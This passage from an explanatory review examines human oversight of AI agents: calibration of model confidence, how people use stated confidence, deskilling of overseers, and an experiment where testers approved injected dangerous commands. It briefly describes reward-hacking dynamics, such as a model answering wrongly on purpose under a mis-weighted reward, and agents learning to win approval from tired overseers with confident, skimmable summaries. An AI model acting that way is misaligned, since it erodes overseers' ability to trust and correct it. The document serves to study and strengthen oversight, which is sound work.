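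Newer models are still often wrong when they express high confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol was right on 81% to 83% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence. Across models from six companies, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol's average confidence on three sets of medical questions exceeded its accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points. With a medium amount of reasoning, it was right on only 41% of the answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) found that it made calibration worse on real-world forecasts.

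The gap was much wider in a test on research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The researchers excluded unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas giving every problem a 10% probability would have scored about 0.09.

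The AUROC was nevertheless 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the model's probabilities to choose which problem to try first, but not to decide whether any of them was worth a month's computing. Similarly, an engineer with twenty alerts and time for five could use an overconfident tool to choose which five to investigate.

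The selection of problems probably made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that picks the problems it predicts it will solve will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. But a tool that sends a message only when its confidence is high selects its cases in much the same way, so a company should check calibration on the messages that people receive.

### Models that judge an agent's work

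The study closest to the engineer's situation is *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished code change and estimated the probability that it was correct. In a variant, the researchers told the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the share of changes that worked.

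| Model | Changes that worked | Overconfidence, ordinary review | Overconfidence, bug hunt | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 39 points | 26 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 points | 40 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 points | 20 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad changes about equally. The researchers calibrated this model much better by rescaling its ordinary estimates with a statistical formula, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling keeps the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. An engineer would then see well-calibrated estimates, but presumably most would be close to 35%, so they would be little help in choosing which changes to inspect.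 Looking for bugs appeared to improve the AUROC for the other two models, but those improvements could be due to chance.

The reviewing models were copies of the ones that wrote the code, so Kaddour and colleagues tested whether this explained their high ratings by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's work on 25 tasks. Both models favoured GPT's changes, and both remained overconfident throughout. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) found that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration by up to 26%. A company could try this cheaply by having the tool rate its diagnosis in a separate step, with the diagnosis presented as someone else's suggestion.

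### Training models to give honest probabilities

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. A guess then costs nothing, and neither does false confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence *q*, the average reward is:

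*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. With honest reporting, the average reward is *p*², so finding answers that are more likely to be right also increases the reward.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they kept the reward for right answers but doubled the weight of the Brier score, the model could in theory earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance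 of being right was below 50%. On one set of questions, accuracy fell by about half on the hardest third or so, from 21% to 10%, and by about a sixth on the easy ones, from 63% to 53%.

Damani and colleagues' version worked much better. On questions like those in its training, their small model had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was almost the same (62% against 63%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. An error of 0.21 would still make a stated 80% hard to rely on. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer.

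This training needs many examples with known answers. For diagnoses, a company could collect them from incidents it has already investigated, and add new ones as its agents change. To learn whether suspending the agent was the best response, it would have to replay each incident with every plausible alternative.

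## Do people use stated confidence well?

Even if the company has checked the tool and found it well calibrated, the engineer still has to use its stated confidence well. People follow confident advice more often than hesitant advice. In experiments this has sometimes improved their decisions, but quite often it has made no difference.

### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence

The most encouraging result comes from another icing simulator. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012) gives as 70% in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other fifteen also saw the aid's confidence in the current case and in the previous four.

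Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the other group made about twice as many errors on the main task. Pilots who saw the updates were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which is valuable in icing because wing and tailplane stalls need nearly opposite recoveries. Presumably a pilot who knows the aid's confidence is low is quicker to blame the advice when the aircraft doesn't respond.

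However, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. It is also unclear whether the display distracted pilots from other tasks. They were supposed to watch for an equipment failure, but everyone in both groups missed it, and Price points out that a task nobody can do won't reveal a difference between the groups. Because the display included a short history, the experiment can't show how much the current confidence helped by itself.

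### Accurate labels that made no difference

Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment was less encouraging. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the aid also labeled its recommendations "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers accurately told these students that recommendations with those labels were right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively.

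| Confidence shown | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 73% |
| Either label (all missions) | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |

Students who saw confidence labels accepted more of the advice labelled "highly confident", whether it was right or wrong, and made those decisions faster. But overall they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than students who saw no labels.

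Using the labels better could have improved the students' accuracy only slightly. The formula for joint accuracy given earlier implies that students with "highly confident" advice were right about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have got by accepting all of it. With "somewhat confident" advice they were right about 82% of the time, far above the aid's 60%. If they had accepted every "highly confident" recommendation and checked the others as they did, their overall accuracy would have risen from about 85% to 86%. They would have gained more by saving time, since they spent about ten seconds on each correct decision in the "highly confident" missions. An engineer with twenty alerts might value the saved time more than an extra percentage point of accuracy.

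In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss reported a drawback of showing confidence. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's confidence that the image contained a target. These numbers were accurate too. For example, a target was present in 75% of the images rated 75%. As the stated confidence rose from 25% to 75%, the share of empty images in which students reported a target rose from 26% to 63% for clear images, and from 41% to 81% for poor ones.

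The rise in false alarms isn't necessarily a mistake, though Spain and Bliss compare it to automation bias. Someone who couldn't make out the image at all should report a target every time the aid gives 75%. They would raise a false alarm on every empty image in that group, but they would be right about 75% of the group overall. With clear images, the students' averages work out to about 70% right, whether the aid gave 75% or 25%. They would have done slightly better by following the aid every time.

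The students also responded to how the aid was described, which is harder to defend. Half heard that it was an advanced expert system, and half heard that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the stated confidence was 75%, those who thought the aid was advanced reported a target in 20.3 of 24 images, compared with 17.8 for the others, although the stated confidence was equally accurate for both groups. The engineer might similarly give more weight to an 80% from a tool with an impressive reputation.

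Several other studies have found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. Price tested confidence displays, including a facial expression, in an aid for choosing prescription drug plans. None improved trust or performance compared with showing no confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues report that Bartlett and McCarley tried a numerical rating, a percentage and odds such as 39:1 in a task where people judged the main colour of an image, and that none of these helped people use the aid better.

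Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that trust can improve without improving decisions. According to *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, people in the study were more willing to trust an AI's predictions when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. That is how people ought to respond, but the decisions they made with the AI were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks, since knowing that a prediction is doubtful doesn't tell them the right answer.

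This could help explain why the pilots benefited, because they could feel how the aircraft was behaving. It can't be the whole explanation, since the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study could check the aid's calculations and caught most of its mistakes. But those students were already checking carefully without the labels, which left less room for improvement. The engineer has a record of approved changes to consult, so a low number could be useful if it prompts a check they would otherwise skip.

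### Confidence that points the wrong way

In an experiment published in 2026, Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, with high, medium or low confidence expressed in words, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

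The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated when the reverse was true. According to the paper's summary, accuracy rose by 20% in the calibrated cases and 2% in the miscalibrated ones. These figures are percentage points, the difference between the share of puzzles people got right before and after seeing the advice. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so a 20-point gain from that level would be a relative improvement of more than three-quarters.

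However, everyone used the same simulated AI, and the researchers classed each of its answers as calibrated or miscalibrated, so the experiment doesn't compare a calibrated tool with a miscalibrated one. Even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong one time in five when it states 80% confidence, and those answers would presumably be classed as miscalibrated. The two sets of answers also came from different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap could be due to how hard the puzzles were. And since every answer came with a stated confidence, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

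The study does show that people rely on stated confidence even when it is nearly worthless. On the 15 puzzles where the AI's confidence was high or low, that confidence correctly indicated whether the AI was right on eight and was misleading on seven. Participants who started with a wrong answer mostly accepted the AI's right answer if the AI was highly confident, and mostly rejected it if the AI wasn't. Participants who started with the right answer gave it up more often when the AI was highly confident in a wrong one.

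They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, with averages of 2.48 and 1.87 on a four-point scale. Whether the confidence was deserved made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). If a company asked its engineers whether they found the tool's advice useful, their answers might therefore mainly reflect how confident the tool had sounded.

People sometimes decided more accurately when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been, according to a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that Fregosi and colleagues cite. This may be because people often give good advice too little weight, as in the experiments described earlier. But exaggerated confidence would be risky for the engineer, because a tool that reported 5% as 15% would cause unnecessary suspensions at the earlier threshold of 10%.

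People also infer confidence from the way an answer is written. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers became better at judging which answers were right. A tool that writes three fluent paragraphs about the customer folder could therefore seem more confident than one that writes a single line, even if both state 80% confidence.

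### When an accurate number doesn't fit the overseer's own judgement

The engineer usually has an opinion about a message too, and has to combine it with the tool's number. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that this can go wrong even if the number is perfectly calibrated. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either the tool's confidence or their own rises. This works well if the true probability rises with both. Calibration doesn't guarantee that, because it only makes the number right on average across all the levels of confidence the person might have.

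Suppose the tool makes 200 diagnoses of unauthorised changes, each with 80% confidence. Half concern customer records and look alarming. Staff know that these records are sensitive, so they usually get approval for changes to them, and only 70% of the diagnoses are right. The other half concern dull configuration files. People often forget to get approval for changes to these, and 90% of the diagnoses are right. The 80% is accurate overall, but an engineer who is more suspicious of the alarming changes will be quickest to suspend the agent in the cases where the tool is most often wrong.

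Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property alignment. The tool's confidence is aligned with the person's if the true probability never falls when either or both rise. They prove that without alignment, in some situations, nobody who combines the two rationally can make the best possible decisions. This can happen even when the person's confidence is a reasonable guide on its own.

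*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from it. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red, and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, because for every probability it gave, half of the piles had a higher share of red cards and half had a lower share, by the same amount. The researchers changed which cards the players saw.

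Suppose the AI gives 60% for two piles, one of which is 45% red and the other 75% red. With biases as strong as those in the experiment, players would typically see roughly these numbers of red cards:

| Pile | AI's probability of red | Reds among 21 cards, misleading sample | Reds among 21 cards, helpful sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% red | 60% | 15 | 4 |
| 75% red | 60% | 11 | 19 |

The AI's number is equally accurate with the helpful samples and the misleading ones. With the helpful samples, the players' own impressions add information to that number. They can guess black for the first pile and red for the second, which is the best guess for both. With the misleading samples, they feel surer of red for the pile that has less of it. To do well, they would have to treat their own confidence as a reason to guess the opposite, which hardly anyone would think of.

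The experiment had about 100 players in each group. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those who saw helpful or unbiased samples then made the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those who saw misleading ones. But some of this difference may come from the misleading cards themselves rather than from how well the AI's number matched the players' confidence.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test. These players saw equally misleading samples, but the researchers used results from another 302 people to adjust the AI's number according to each player's confidence. In the engineer's case, this would mean displaying 70% for the alarming changes and 90% for the dull ones. The adjustment made the AI's confidence fit the players' much better, but it increased the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points. For players whose first guess was wrong, even that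 gain was uncertain.

In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also analysed about 15,000 judgements from four other tasks. People with an AI's help outperformed the AI alone in only one task, the one where the two kinds of confidence fitted best. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weak because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways.

The mathematical argument is convincing, but its practical importance is less clear. For an oversight tool to adjust its numbers, the engineer would have to enter an opinion before every message, and the tool would need enough results to identify when that opinion is misleading. Most companies probably wouldn't do this for a gain of two percentage points. It might be easier to identify the kinds of cases in which the engineer's suspicions are usually wrong and tell the engineer about them.

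### A number, a phrase or nothing?

No experiment described here compares all three options in a task like the engineer's, so the choice between them is partly guesswork.

A number is probably best when the engineer has to weigh a probability against the consequences of a decision, provided the company has checked the tool's calibration on similar cases. If the threshold for suspending an agent is 10%, the engineer can compare it with a stated 5% or 15%. "Somewhat confident" wouldn't help, because it could easily mean either.

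A phrase such as "highly confident" may be enough when the engineer only needs to decide what to look at first. Tatasciore and colleagues cite research in which alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms that gave only "ok" or "too high". They also cite evidence that people judge about equally well from words and from numbers. But the words need a fixed meaning. Fregosi and colleagues point out that 75% counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another. Tatasciore and colleagues told their students that "highly confident" meant right nine times in ten. Giving engineers a definition like this would avoid the problem, if the figure is true.

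It is probably better not to show a tool's confidence if nobody has checked it or if it barely separates right diagnoses from wrong ones, because people will act on it anyway, as they did with the logic puzzles. For example, an engineer could learn almost as much from being told once that about a third of GPT-5.2-Codex's code changes work as from seeing its rescaled estimates.

A company that wants to show engineers the tool's confidence can follow Price's advice and first compare engineers who see it with a group who don't. If those who see it make no better decisions and save no time, there is little reason to keep the display.

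## Do people lose skills by relying on decision aids?

To judge a recommendation, the engineer has to know what a normal backup looks like and where to check when something seems wrong. Engineers learn this largely by doing the work themselves, and a good tool leaves them less of it to do.

People call the possible result "deskilling", but the word covers several different problems. Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised change, the tool gives no warning, and an engineer who has used the tool for two years misses the change too. There are at least four possible reasons:

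- The engineer's skill has decayed. Two years ago they would have spotted the change in the command log.
- They never acquired the skill, because they have had the tool since their first day.
- They have lost track of the situation. They can read a log perfectly well, but they don't know which jobs are running tonight or what their colleagues changed this week.
- They are making less effort. They could have found the change, but they skimmed the log because they expected the tool to catch anything serious.

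A company that only counts the changes its engineers miss can't tell why they miss them. An engineer who has relaxed could do well again tomorrow, while one who has lost track might need half an hour to catch up. An engineer whose skill has decayed needs practice to restore it, and one who never learned the skill needs teaching.

### Bainbridge's argument

In the 1983 paper on process plants, Bainbridge explained how automation could cause the first three of these problems. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves people with the rare, difficult cases. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand every day.

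Studies of plant operators found that experienced operators move a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and let the output swing around the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may operate the plant like a beginner again. They will then find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

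Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace experience. In 1983, many of the people who supervised automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators wouldn't have.

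An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do that, and neither does the engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning.

The argument oddly implies that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. Bainbridge drew on research into memory, attention and plant control, but didn't test the argument as a whole. Later researchers have tested parts of it. In the laboratory studies described earlier, for example, people often did worse by hand after an aid broke down if the aid had been more automated.

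### Pilots who rarely navigate by hand

Some of the clearest evidence that unused skills decay comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The researchers trained pilots until they could fly proficiently by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

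Casner and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly all the time but leave these tasks to automation. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned automatic systems on and off. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make.) Even so, their handling was mostly sound. The main exception was speed during an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director on and two with it off.

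The pilots had much more trouble without the computer that normally guides the aircraft along its route. All 16 had learned to navigate with the older radio equipment, but none still practised using it alone. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six didn't fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

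The researchers also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned them. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but twelve of the sixteen strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who didn't compare the reading with the cockpit's other altimeters, which were working. An engineer whose tool gives no warning could similarly notice that a log looks odd without working out why.

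Casner and colleagues tested these pilots only once and had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand, so they couldn't show that the pilots' skills had declined. A decline is a reasonable inference, given the 1971 result and how little the pilots practised, but some may never have been very good at these tasks.

The experiment also provides some evidence about lost awareness. About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when the pilots were. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who stop paying attention lose them. It may also be that some pilots are less attentive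 than others, with or without a computer.

### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported an apparent loss of skill within about three months. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The clinics used the system on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

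Before the clinics had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After the clinics got it, the doctors found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because this was an observational study, other changes that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The later patients were also slightly younger. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, but the patients may have differed in unmeasured ways. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls,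 as would tend to happen if chance had made their earlier rates unusually high.

When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. That could easily happen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. It could also happen if the doctors had become less careful in general.

Even if the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors performed almost as many unaided examinations in the second period as in the first. They may instead have got into the habit of searching less thoroughly. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. Their own study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would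 have helped test this explanation.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

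| Doctors | Before using AI | With AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a rate anywhere between about 23% (a fall) and about 31% (a rise), so it doesn't rule out a loss of five points. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

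Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any harm may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading name for it, because the doctors still had the skill but were using it less. Sánchez's review calls the Polish result an early signal and reports no other direct evidence, but it doesn't cover the Norwegian trial.

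### Programmers who didn't learn

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses that term to distinguish this from the decline of an expert who stops practising.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The assistant, GPT-4o, could write full solutions to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

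The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is probably the skill an overseer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI had to deal with more errors of their own, with a median of three compared with one for the group with AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of nearly all the sessions and identified six patterns:

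| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
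| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The comparison between programmers with and without AI doesn't have this problem, but it covers only about an hour of learning, and the participants had less reason to learn Trio than people who need it for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect learning to fall further with agents that do more of the work, but they didn't test this.

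*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, reports a similar result but has weaker evidence. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Again, people who ask for help may be weaker from the start. The study also found that people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A company that judges its engineers by their work with the tool could overestimate their skill in the same way.

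### An accounting firm that didn't notice

Loss of skill can go unnoticed for years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had long relied on software that automated part of their work. The accountants were still responsible for the results, but neither they nor their managers had recognised that the staff no longer understood the automated tasks well enough to cope if the software failed.

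Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how the accountants' reliance on the software reinforced itself. As they relied on it, they paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its output less carefully, which made them more dependent on it. A study of one firm can't show how common such a decline is or prove what caused it, but it does give companies a reason not to count on their engineers to report that their skills are getting worse.

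### Does oversight itself make overseers worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because overseers' skill and attention decline as agents do more of the work and leave them fewer chances to look for evidence or weigh alternatives. Overseers then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

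Developers may train agents using people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, this training could lead agents to produce more such summaries, which would weaken oversight further.

Direct evidence supports some of these steps. The 1971 experiment showed that pilots' mental skills fade when they stop using them, and Shen and Tamkin showed that people learn less about a new task when AI helps with it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers took both shortcuts above when supervising coding agents.

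The evidence on whether supervising agents for months makes people worse at catching the agents' mistakes is still indirect. A direct test would measure the same overseers before and after. Mitchell and colleagues instead draw analogies from studies of people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and from developers' accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive. They present the decline in skill as a potential problem, and it remains a hypothesis.

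Overseeing work also differs from handing it over. An engineer who investigates every message spends much of the day reading logs and records, and might well get better at it. The argument that people lose skills by relying on decision aids is more convincing for an engineer who approves nearly everything, like the users who accepted 93% of an agent's permission requests.

### Skills that nobody needs, and aids that teach

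Some skills aren't worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, but they see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers, who may no longer need to remember the exact syntax of every command but still need to understand code and find errors in it.

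The engineer could probably forget the commands that change a folder's settings without much harm, but forgetting how to tell whether a backup needs write access would matter much more. How much skill the engineer needs also depends on whether there is a safe way to stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. If suspending an agent causes only one failed backup, the engineer on duty at night needs less skill than a pilot, as long as somebody can work out the next morning what happened.

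Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow in real time. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it won't happen.

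Aids can also build skills, depending on whether the person or the aid does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect.

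A tool that recommends "Suspend the agent and restore the settings" is more like the maths tutor, because it supplies the answer. The system in the Norwegian trial also pointed out polyps to doctors, and the inexperienced doctors found more while using it but showed no clear gain afterwards. An engineer would probably learn more from a tool that let them diagnose a problem first and then gave feedback on their reasoning.

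### Practice without the aid

Aviation offers some guidance on how often people need to practise. In the 1971 experiment, four months without flying damaged the pilots' mental skills. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that pilots need only occasional practice to keep up well-learned physical skills, but have to practise mental skills more often, however well they first learned them. The rules that Casner and colleagues describe reflect this difference. A pilot may still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but loses permission to fly by instruments after six months.

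Those intervals may not suit other work. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on retaining skills, notes that people have struggled for decades to find the most cost-effective way to maintain rarely used skills. Monthly practice might be a cautious starting point for an engineer who oversees agents, but that is a guess. The company could improve on it by testing engineers without the tool one, three and six months after a practice session to see when their results begin to drop.

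Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to practise fast physical reactions. Casner and colleagues also cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain the mental skills of flying. The engineer could investigate past incidents in a safe copy of the system, with the recommending tool switched off. The company should then tell the engineer what really happened, because people need to find out whether their reasoning was right.

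The exercises also have to vary. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven handled the simulated failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge argued that, since nobody can simulate unknown faults, training should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. For the engineer, this means practising on many kinds of incident, including some where the agent did nothing wrong.

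Telling people to work without AI may not stop them from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, even after explicit warnings. A company may have to turn the tool off during practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular unaided work and switching people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but they don't say how often. Casner and colleagues propose that pilots could instead keep their skills by following the automation more actively, but they doubt this would be easy, because people struggle to pay attention to a system that seldom fails.

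Practice can't solve every problem that people call deskilling. If the engineer finds the unauthorised change in every exercise but misses similar ones at work, more exercises probably won't help. The company should look instead at how many alerts the engineer has to handle, how much time they have to catch up at the start of a shift, and whether they have come to expect the tool to find everything.

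## What happens when AI helps people oversee AI?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people monitoring aircraft, patients or industrial plants. In a few recent experiments, people oversee an AI, sometimes with help from another AI. None tests a recommendation quite like "Suspend the agent and restore the settings, 80% confidence." Several instead test whether people defer to the AI they are supposed to be checking.

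### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments, with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment, with an agent that asked for permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

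The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

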